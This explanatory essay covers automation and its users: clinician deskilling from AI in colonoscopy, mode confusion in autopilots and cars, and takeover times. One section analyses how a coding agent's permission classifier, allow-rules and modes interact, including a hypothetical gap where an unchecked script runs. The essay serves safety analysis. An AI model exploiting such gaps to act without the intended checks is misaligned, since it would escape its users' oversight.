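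Even with complete feedback, one person may not notice a change in an AI's error rate. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4% and a nurse learns the outcome of all of the next 50 cases, there is still a 40% chance that the nurse will see at most one error, the number expected at the old rate. A hospital that pools 5,000 cases would expect about 200 errors instead of 100 and would almost certainly notice the difference. Sánchez similarly writes that clinicians at the bedside can recognise an output that plainly contradicts what they see, but not a gradual decline across a group of patients.

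### Evidence that AI erodes skill

Users also need some ability to judge what the machine produces, and Bainbridge argued that this ability fades without practice. Users may then hold an outdated belief about themselves, such as "I would notice if the AI missed something", which may have been true before the AI arrived. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish this loss, deskilling, from "upskilling inhibition", in which a trainee never gains the skill.

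Scientific American reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Evidence that this deskilling happens is more limited, and much of it comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

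Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors regularly worked both with and without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the change with those from roughly the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

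The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter might explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Counting those done with AI, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but the records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. Doctors may also have inspected the bowel more quickly because they were busier, and the records did not include the inspection times needed to check this.

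Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The data fit two explanations. Either the doctors' own performance had dropped by more than the AI could make up, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it made the same doctors worse when they worked unaided in the comparison group. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after.

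Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and focused when they had to work without it. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for a change of habit that could reverse quickly.

A later trial supports that possibility. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori et al., 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

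| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI. Neither group showed a clear loss or a lasting gain after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, a fall as large as the Polish one would give an odds ratio of about 0.73 for the last phase compared with the first. The trial's 95% confidence interval, before adjustment for differences between patients, is 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely on this measure.

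Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. The effect may fade once the AI is gone. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial would also have missed a decline that affected only polyps smaller than 5 mm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI came into use. This is evidence against a general effect of alternating, although doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons.

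Sánchez calls the evidence for deskilling a "signal" that still needs testing, drawing on nine main studies that include the Polish one but not the Norwegian trial. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* likewise finds little evidence so far of widespread deskilling. The two colonoscopy studies leave open the possibility of a temporary dip in skill among people who use AI part of the time, but they do not show that experienced doctors lose the skill permanently.

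The evidence about learners is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment, although the subjects were not clinicians. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of nearly 1,000 high-school maths students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Students given a chatbot that could supply answers scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. Students given an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem scored 127% higher in practice and did no worse in the exam. Both tools would have looked successful if judged only by practice scores.

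Not every skill is worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But a hospital that expects doctors to catch what the AI misses, or to carry on when the AI is unavailable, still depends on their unaided skill.

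### What an analyst can require

If an analyst finds that safety depends on what a user believes about the AI, the analyst can require the developer and the hospital to keep that belief up to date. Release notes should describe changes in behaviour. In the invented example, the note "Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%" would not help the doctor, but "This version misses some readmissions among elderly patients" could cut the wrong decisions from 20 to 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining to users how a model has changed, though they do not present this as a result. Ophthalmology Times reports on a set of "flight rules" for clinical AI, which borrow the aviation principle that a user who no longer understands the automation should reduce it step by step until they understand it again. A user with an outdated belief has no reason to think that this principle applies to them, so they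 need the release note first.

Developers can test compatibility by running the same cases through both versions and listing those that only the old one got right. They should report these by patient group, since an overall score can hide a cluster of errors where users have stopped checking. The game gives direct, if artificial, evidence that compatible updates help. Bansal and colleagues also show how to train for compatibility, by minimising

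L + λD

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. In their simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a high level cost more. In medicine it would be hard to justify keeping a much less accurate model to suit doctors' habits if a clear warning could change the habits instead.

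To give staff feedback on errors, hospitals need to track outcomes, pool them across staff and report them back, including for cases in which the user accepted the AI's advice. Workers in the game learned the AI's new pattern of errors when they saw the result of each decision. It is unclear whether a busy doctor would learn such a pattern from monthly figures. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI, which would at least show whether it is declining.

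Scheduled unaided practice is the obvious remedy for fading skill, and *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. But in the Polish study, detection fell in unaided colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, even though almost half of colonoscopies in that period were unaided. If the fall was real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

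Airline pilots must meet a more demanding requirement by passing simulator tests every six months, according to Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine whom AAMC interviewed. He suggests that medical AI should sometimes test or coach its users. Results from the maths tutor offer some support for coaching, and Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, also reports that tools which guide people may help them keep their skills. Unlike ordinary unaided work, a simulator test has an examiner who knows the right answer and can tell the pilot what went wrong. A hospital could try the same by having its endoscopists review recorded colonoscopies with the AI off, then showing them the growths they missed.

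## Mode confusion, from designed modes to learned ones

A doctor's beliefs about an AI may take months to go out of date, but a pilot's belief about an autopilot can become false within a second when the autopilot changes mode. A mode is a way of operating with its own rules for how the machine responds. On an infusion pump, for example, the same arrow key might raise the dose in one mode and lengthen the gap between doses in another.

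A mode error occurs when a user takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the person has lost track of the mode and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes. Mode confusion is the underlying mismatch between how the automation is operating and how its user believes it is operating. It may last for some time before it causes an error, or may never cause one.

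Mode awareness includes knowing which mode is active, how well the active system performs, and which tasks it leaves to the person. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) takes the concept from a 1995 paper by the human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods. A driver may see that the steering assistant is on and still be wrong about whether they must keep their hands on the wheel.

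Pilots often report such problems. In a 1999 Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, 73% had accidentally selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still surprised them (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, 2003).

### A definition that analysts can check

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, found it "surprisingly unclear" what earlier researchers meant by mode confusion, and proposed a mathematical definition. They define modes by a machine's visible behavior, because users don't see its inner workings. Two modes are different only if the machine may later behave differently in a way that matters for safety, whether or not anyone has named them.

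To decide whether a user is confused, Bredereke and Lankenau compare the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it (P) with the behaviour that the user expects (E). There is no mode confusion if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(E) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(E)

A trace is a sequence of events, such as "button pressed, light on". A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform next. Under the first condition, the machine never does anything the user had ruled out. Under the second, it never fails to do something the user was sure would happen. For example, after someone dials a number, a telephone should give either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and it should not start to ring itself. A breach of either condition is an "automation surprise", and a breach that affects safety is a mode confusion.

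Under this definition, users who are unsure what will happen are not confused as long as they know they are unsure. A driver who expects the car to brake within one to three seconds is not confused when it takes two. Other researchers had required the user's model to match the machine exactly, which Bredereke and Lankenau consider stricter than necessary. They accept that uncertainty has a drawback, because someone who has to keep several possibilities in mind can lose track of them.

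The definition also separates four causes. Users may have learned the machine's rules wrongly, left out an important detail when simplifying them, missed a signal, or lost their place in rules they know well. A better manual would help users who learned the rules wrongly, but not those who missed a signal.

The weak point of comparing a machine's rules with the user's expectations is that an analyst has to write those expectations down. Mental models differ between people and change as people learn and forget, so analysts tend to use the model a careful reader would get from the training material. Bredereke and Lankenau cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who defended this by arguing that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. They also cite an objection by Hourizi and Johnson, who found that part of the problem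 is people's tendency to notice whatever confirms the mode they already believe in, which a comparison of rules would miss.

### Six features that invite confusion

Leveson and colleagues identified six features of a design that can lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later paper from the same group, looked for them in a flight management system modelled loosely on that of the MD-11 airliner. They made up many of the details, so their examples show how to find a fault and are not evidence of one in the real aircraft. The six features are easiest to recognise from cases:

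- Ambiguous interfaces. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, its display read "3.3". The crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, which is about 1,000 feet per minute, but in the active mode the figure meant 3,300 feet per minute. The crash killed 87 people.
- Inconsistent behaviour. During a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, an Airbus A330 unexpectedly entered a mode for capturing a set altitude and crashed. That mode had no pitch protection, although all the others did, according to Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*.
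- Indirect mode transitions. If the aircraft in Rodriguez and colleagues' model is still too fast as it nears an altitude with a speed limit, the software stops the descent without any command from the pilot.
- Lack of appropriate feedback. During that change, the part of the display that names the current mode stays the same. The pilot sees only a message about excess speed.
- Limits on operator authority. Bredereke and Lankenau studied a robotic wheelchair whose software sets the speed to zero when the user is about to steer into an obstacle. A user who doesn't know about the limit could think that the joystick has failed.
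- Unintended side effects. On the MD-88 airliner, a pilot who changes the rate of climb at the wrong moment also cancels the altitude at which the aircraft was supposed to stop climbing.

A designer can't simply remove all six. Joshi and colleagues point out that indirect transitions are a natural result of delegating work to a machine, and that some side effects are convenient, such as a system turning itself on when the user selects one of its functions. A reviewer can use the list to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge each case.

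### Running the machine and the belief together

A NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulator missions revealed the side effect on the MD-88. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) uses one of these flights to show how analysts could have found the problem in advance. The captain was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet and set that altitude as the limit. As the aircraft approached it, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this disarmed the original limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute, which cancelled the levelling-off and left nothing to stop the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm", and levelled the aircraft at about 5,500 feet.

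To analyse this, Rushby and colleagues model both the autopilot and the pilot's belief about it as state machines. A state machine is a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The pilot's belief has three states: holding an altitude, climbing to a limit and climbing without a limit. The pilot believes that setting a limit during an unlimited climb changes it to a climb to that limit, and that the aircraft holds its altitude once it reaches the limit. In the pilot's belief, changing the climb rate neither sets nor removes a limit.

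The autopilot has a fourth state, levelling off, which it enters when the aircraft nears the limit. Changing the climb rate in that state makes the aircraft climb without a limit. The analyst then feeds the same events to both machines.

| Event | Pilot's belief | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Holding altitude | Holding altitude |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Climbing without a limit | Climbing without a limit |
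| Pilot sets 5,000 feet as the limit | Climbing to a limit | Climbing to a limit |
| Aircraft gets near 5,000 feet | Climbing to a limit | Levelling off |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing to a limit | Climbing without a limit |

The fourth event doesn't cause a problem yet, because the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet in either state. The analyst therefore treats "climbing to a limit" and "levelling off" as equivalent, since a pilot's model should leave out details that don't matter. After the fifth event, the two machines are in states that are not equivalent, and the analyst has found a possible mode confusion. The pilot may not find out until later. In this case, nothing looked odd until the aircraft flew through 5,000 feet.

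It would be better to change the autopilot's rules than to make the display clearer, because this captain could not have read even a clearer display in a tenth of a second. The autopilot could, for example, keep the limit armed until the aircraft is level, although a new rule can also surprise pilots in new ways.

### What model checking and STPA add

For five events and a handful of states, an analyst can do this on paper. Real systems may have millions of states, so Rushby and colleagues recommend a model checker, a program that searches every state the machines can reach. They report that one checker, Murphi, found the MD-88 problem in a fraction of a second from a few dozen lines of specification. When the analysts changed the autopilot to fix the problem, Murphi found another surprise in the new version, and then another after a further fix. An earlier review by hand, using Leveson's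 six features, had spotted the automatic switch to levelling off but did not report the surprise in the first corrected version.

Without modelling the pilot, Joshi and colleagues searched the specification of a flight guidance system for every way it could enter its default mode for controlling roll. They began with 19 known ways and used software to try to prove that there were no others. The failed proof revealed two more that people familiar with the specification had overlooked. Butler and colleagues had earlier used the same approach to find indirect transitions. They stated as a theorem that the mode never changes unless the crew has done something, and each gap in the attempted proof identified a case in which it does.

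This kind of search can also find hidden modes, which affect how the system responds but do not appear on the display. Joshi and colleagues found that the effect of one switch depended partly on a setting on the copilot's side, which the pilot could see only by looking across at the copilot's display. They thought this was probably not a significant source of confusion. They also proved that any two different combinations of modes in their model would produce different displays, though not that a busy pilot would notice the difference.

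*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to the problem and tries it on the Boeing 777 autopilot. The adapted method uses the controllers' process models to identify sources of mode confusion and to write requirements that eliminate them. STPA begins with losses, which helps analysts decide which mismatches matter. They can also include training, organisational pressure and two crew members with different beliefs, and they don't need a complete formal specification. On the MD-88, STPA would be good for working out why a captain might speed up the climb so close to the limit. But it doesn't search exhaustively, so a model checker would be more likely to find the exact sequence of events that makes this dangerous.

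### Drivers who confuse two levels of automation

Cars now have the same problem because one vehicle can offer several levels of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. At Level 3 the driver can stop supervising until the car asks them to take over. Kim and colleagues studied 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg in 2022, in a Volvo that offered both levels as well as manual driving. The Level 2 system was real. For Level 3, a professional hidden in the back seat did the driving. Each driver spent about 45 minutes on the road and tried two display designs. The researchers counted these problems:

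| What drivers did | Number of times | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues give both 4 and 15 as the number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable. The lower figure is more plausible because *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), which apparently analyses the same drives, reports only five drivers who made the broader type of error that includes these attempts.

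Some of the behaviour in the table may not be mode confusion. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, as if to test what the car would do. The confusion was clearer among the three drivers who were unsure after Level 3 ended. Two of them expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it returned to manual driving. All three cases followed the first time the car asked the driver to take over, so this confusion may fade quickly with experience.

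Novakazi and colleagues counted 25 mode confusions among eight of the drivers and attributed 24 of them to a misunderstanding of what the two systems were for. All the drivers had received an explanation of both systems before they set off. Ten of the confusions occurred with the older display and 15 with a redesigned one meant to make the car's capabilities and the driver's responsibilities clearer. Eight people are too few to show that the redesign was worse, but there is no sign that it was much better.

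The count includes both dangerous confusions and some that look harmless. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop watching the road. A driver who makes the reverse mistake will watch the road unnecessarily, but in two cases such a driver also misunderstood a request to take over. The driver thought the alert was about their grip and moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would return control.

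The Dutch research organisation TNO found different problems when it drove a production BMW 740d near Düsseldorf to find out whether regulators could check cars for mode confusion before approving them. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) first tried to map the car's modes and transitions using the owner's manual. The manual did not make clear which mode the car would be in after its Level 3 system switched off, so the team had to drive the car to find out. They had also concluded from the manual that hands-off Level 2 would start automatically when conditions allowed, but the car displayed that it was "ready" and started it only when the driver let go of the wheel.

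On another drive, Level 3 had been active for only a few seconds in slow traffic when the cars ahead sped up and the BMW prompted its driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor with hands lightly touching the wheel, and nothing happened. In Level 3, the accelerator works only when the driver is gripping the wheel, as international regulations require. This limit on operator authority is useful because it stops an accidental knock of the pedal from cancelling the automation. But accelerating had seemed right for the traffic, and the car did not indicate that the driver needed a firmer grip. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest a spoken or audible warning to grip the wheel.

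They also criticise the message "Personal Pilot ending soon" because it had no countdown, so the driver had to guess how much time remained. These were pilot tests of a method, so they show that such problems exist in a car on sale but don't measure how often drivers meet them. The team also doubts that its test cases covered every condition that could trigger a problem.

Older studies suggest that drivers often learn about a mode change from the car's movement rather than its display. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues in which people driving a Tesla thought it was steering itself when it wasn't. They tended to realise this when the car did something unexpected or when a researcher asked, and one driver worked it out from having to turn the wheel. Drivers may take longer to notice if the car drifts gently on a straight road.

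### The permission modes of a coding agent

Coding agents also have modes, though users may think of them as settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains a change in how the company's coding agent gets permission to act. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command, unless the user has written a rule that allows it. In auto mode, a second AI system called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A third mode bypasses permission checks. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

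Auto mode suspends users' very broad allow-rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This design has all six of Leveson's features.

| Feature | Where it appears in Claude Code |
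|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | A command that runs without a prompt may have passed the classifier, matched an allow-rule or had no check at all |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The same allow-rule works in manual mode and has no effect in auto mode |
| Indirect mode transition | Repeated blocks bring back manual approval without a command from the user |
| Lack of feedback | The settings file still contains a broad rule while auto mode has suspended it |
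| Limit on operator authority | The classifier never approves sending secrets outside, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |
| Unintended side effect | A user who leaves auto mode for one blocked command also restores the broad rules |

The last two can combine badly. Suppose a developer writes the Python rule in spring and forgets it. Auto mode becomes the default in August, and for two months the classifier checks every Python command. In October it blocks an upload the developer wants, so the developer switches to manual mode, expecting to approve each action. The agent asks about the upload, but then it runs a Python script that neither the classifier nor the developer has checked, and the script deletes a folder.

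The developer's belief and the real system can be written as two state machines. They differ in manual mode, where the developer believes the agent always asks for approval but the real system has an exception. The two machines behave identically until the first Python command. A model checker could find this sequence easily, since there are few modes, rules and counters. If the automatic return to manual approval also restores the broad rules, a developer could reach the same state without switching modes.

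The problem could affect many people. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and many of these rules permitted almost anything in practice. Auto mode can still be a reasonable choice, especially as its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's tests. Some indirect transitions are also easy to notice. When repeated blocks bring back manual approval, for example, the user starts to see prompts again. The restored Python rule is more dangerous because the only sign of it is the absence of a prompt.

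Anthropic could deal with much of this by asking users who leave auto mode whether they want their broad rules back, and by marking suspended rules as suspended wherever it lists them. The first change would add a prompt when Anthropic is trying to reduce prompts, but only users with broad rules would see it, and only when they leave auto mode.

### Modes that nobody designed

Engineers design the modes in autopilots and permission systems. A learned system can also change its behaviour with its inputs, and there may be no setting that records the change. An implicit mode is a distinct pattern of behaviour that no display, label or specification names. It differs from the hidden modes that Joshi and colleagues found, which were in the specification and missing only from the display.

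Bredereke and Lankenau's definition seems to allow for implicit modes, since it depends only on what the machine may do next. Taken literally, however, it would give a large neural network a new mode for almost every input. Bredereke and Lankenau avoid this in designed systems by ignoring differences that don't affect safety. For a learned system, it makes sense to call a shift a mode only if the user needs to act differently because of it and it depends on a recurring condition that a user could learn. A system whose errors have no pattern is just unreliable, and describing it in terms of modes would wrongly suggest that the user can tell when it is safe.

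An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Suppose such a policy stops for pedestrians at crossings with fresh paint but often fails to stop where the paint has worn away. This change in behavior can be called a mode because drivers can see the worn paint and need to be ready to brake there. The dashboard would show the same symbol at both crossings. In the Volvo at Gothenburg, the Level 2 system stopped steering when it could no longer detect the lane markings but kept controlling the speed. Engineers had designed that change, so they could put it in the manual and on the display. The neural network's developer would have to discover the change at worn crossings before it could tell drivers about it.

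A service that routes requests between models is easier to analyse. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasoned for longer, depending on factors such as the request's apparent complexity. These models are ordinary modes because they are listed and the service can record which one answered, but they become hidden modes if the user can't see which is in use. Users also can't predict from the list when the router will switch, because the choice depends on each request. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the switching had failed for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. People who tried it in those hours could easily have formed a lasting opinion of GPT-5 based on the wrong model.

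Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Users need to know when this has happened, as well as that it can happen. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to check some code for security flaws and is told there are none. If the weaker model answered, the engineer may trust the code more than they should. With a label on the answer, they could ask someone else to check, but with only a general notice they would doubt every answer equally or, more likely, doubt none.

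OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. "Drift" describes this gradual decline better than "mode" does, because there is no moment at which one mode ends and another begins. But when a conversation exceeds what the model can read at once, some services replace the early part with a summary, which is a sudden change. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "never touch the production database", the user will believe that the rule still applies when the model no longer has it. This is mode confusion in the ordinary sense, and the service can identify exactly when it made the summary.

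Much of the analysis still works when the modes are implicit. An STPA team can still define the losses, draw the control structure, and ask what the user believes and where the belief came from. A model checker can search the designed parts around the learned one, including routers' lists of models, permission rules and speed limits. It can also cover the learned part by assuming that this part may do anything at any moment. If the surrounding controls prevent a hazard under that assumption, implicit modes can't cause it. But users who made the same assumption would have no idea what to do, even though they could never be surprised and so, by Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, would never be confused.

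A user's belief about a neural network can't be compared with a complete description of the network, because nobody has one. Testers can compare the network's behaviour under different conditions, which may reveal an implicit mode but can't show that there are no others.

### Remedies

The oldest advice is to have fewer modes. Bredereke and Lankenau trace it to Sarter and Woods, among others, and mention a proposal to design aircraft around the pilot's task even if that means giving up some functions. Manufacturers that sell cars on their features have little reason to follow this advice. Kim and colleagues recommend an easier change, making transitions consistent so that drivers always know what they will be responsible for afterwards. The Volvo's rule of returning to manual driving was consistent and still confused drivers who expected Level 2, but drivers have to learn such a rule only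 once.

The usual suggestion is better feedback, which works best when the user has time to act on it. Rodriguez and colleagues propose that their flight system announce "stop descent" and "begin descent", which would tell the pilot what the aircraft is doing as well as that it is too fast. They note that this would make confusion less likely but would not remove the indirect transition. The Gothenburg drives suggest that a clearer display does little for people who have misunderstood what a system is for. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones, so longer training might help more than the introduction their own drivers received. Butler and colleagues propose training pilots with an extra display, absent from real cockpits, that shows how the mode logic works.

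The Bremen wheelchair's remedy for mode confusion does not depend on the user noticing anything. When the chair steers around an obstacle, the user is likely to keep the joystick where it was, unaware that the software has taken over. Without a correction, the chair would then head in the wrong direction after passing the obstacle. Its designers therefore made it return to its original heading unless the user moves the joystick. This works when the software can guess what the user wants. In a coding agent, the equivalent would be to keep the stricter rule after a mode change until the user explicitly relaxes it.

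Bredereke and Lankenau recommend that designers make the machine's choices predictable and document its requirements rigorously, but the developer of a neural network can do this only for the parts around the network. Routing services can label each answer with the model that produced it and notify users when they have summarised a conversation. Most users will probably stop reading the labels on routine answers, so it might be better to show one only when the answer comes from a model other than the one the user chose.

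Developers can also search for implicit modes by varying one condition at a time. Suppose a car stopped at 198 of 200 freshly painted crossings but only 130 of 200 worn ones. Its developer could then describe this mode in the manual and, until it retrained the network, make the car slow down wherever the paint is worn.

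## Handing control back to a person

Some mode changes are also handovers, which transfer control from automation to a person or the reverse. When the Volvo at Gothenburg left Level 3, its driver had to start driving again, whether or not they had been following the traffic. Bainbridge warned that people usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and researchers have since measured how quickly people can take over.

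### Seven stages and one deadline

A handover to a person has seven stages. The machine detects that it is reaching its limit and gives a signal. The person re-engages, which for a driver means looking up and getting hands and feet into position. The person then rebuilds a picture of the situation, decides what to do, acts, and checks that the action is working. After detection, the handover succeeds only if

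time available > signalling + re-engaging + rebuilding the picture + deciding + acting + checking

The time available runs from when the machine detects its limit until the hazard arrives, so late detection leaves less time for the rest of the handover.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h, or 33 metres a second, when a truck stops in its lane and the driver has to take over. The car warns the driver ten seconds before it would hit the truck, which is then 333 metres away. The times below are illustrative.

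| Stage | Time used | Distance used |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the warning and look up | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Get hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake | 1.5 s | 50 m |
| Look at the road and mirrors | 3.0 s | 100 m |
| Decide to brake instead of changing lane | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Brake firmly to a stop | 2.8 s | 93 m |
| Total | 9.3 s | 309 m |

Braking takes 5.6 seconds, but it counts as 2.8 here because the car would cover the same 93 metres in 2.8 seconds at its initial speed. While braking, the driver checks that the car is slowing, so the check adds no time unless something is wrong. If something is wrong, the driver has 0.7 seconds, or 24 metres, to correct it.

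Holding a phone or tablet adds about 1.3 seconds to take-over time on average (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*). With that delay, the car in the example would still be travelling at about 55 km/h when it hit the truck.

### How handovers differ and how they fail

In a planned handover, the timing is known in advance, as when a car gives notice two kilometres before its motorway exit. In a requested handover, the machine meets something it can't handle and asks the person to take over. In an abrupt handover, the machine gives up control as it gives the signal, so the person has to work out what is happening while already in charge. A machine that never detects its limit may give no useful warning, as happened when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

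A handover can also be incomplete, or fail without the person or the software detecting it. For example, a nurse presses "resume automatic dosing" and walks away, but the command never reaches the pump. The nurse believes the software is controlling the dose. The software has no record of the command, so it raises no alarm.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, used STPA to look for such failures between operators and AI in nuclear plants. They describe inadequate takeovers as prolonged, spontaneous, incorrect or incomplete, and find unsafe actions in handovers both to and from the operator. An operator may keep watching for a sign of trouble that has already appeared, or take over without understanding the state of the reactor. The machine may take control too late from an incapacitated operator, or the operator may keep control during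 a phase that only the machine can manage safely.

Mascherona and colleagues argue that highly automated reactors should be acceptable only if the risk of the handover is acceptable. This test is sensible, but their analysis covers a generic plant and gives no probabilities, so engineers would have to repeat it for a real design before they could say whether the design passes.

### How long drivers take

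The largest body of measurements comes from driving. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. Takeover time is the time from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

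The longest average takeover time came from an experiment in which the warning counted down from 60 seconds. Those drivers could probably have taken over sooner but used some of the minute they had, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they feel they need to. They also compared conditions within the same studies.

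| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

Having taken over once affects how a person handles the next takeover, which is a reason to distrust the overall average. Many participants took over several times in one session, whereas a driver on the road may not have seen a takeover request for months. Only five of the studies used a real car.

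*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds before a driver takes over. Many experiments use seven seconds, although an early one found that drivers given that much warning were poorly aware of the situation. In a test at 100 km/h with a ten-second warning, drivers took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to take over, with a median of 3.5, and the experimenters considered ten seconds enough.

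Liang and colleagues propose that cars should adapt the warning to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

One analysis of the studies that recommended a time budget found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, more than two-thirds of the warning period comes after the driver has begun to act. The analysis also concluded that too long a warning can make things worse, since drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm.

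An adaptive warning could help a driver who is holding a phone, if a camera in the car can detect the phone. But the car has to predict the takeover time before it gives the warning, and the prediction doesn't increase the distance at which its sensors can detect a stopped truck.

### Why averages hide the dangerous cases

Most takeover times are around two or three seconds, with a long tail of slower ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a collision depends on this tail, which may include a driver who has fallen asleep. Their data understate the tail because studies usually left out participants who never responded. They found that takeover times varied more in conditions with longer averages (a correlation of 0.82), so an average gives some information about the slow drivers, but they warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

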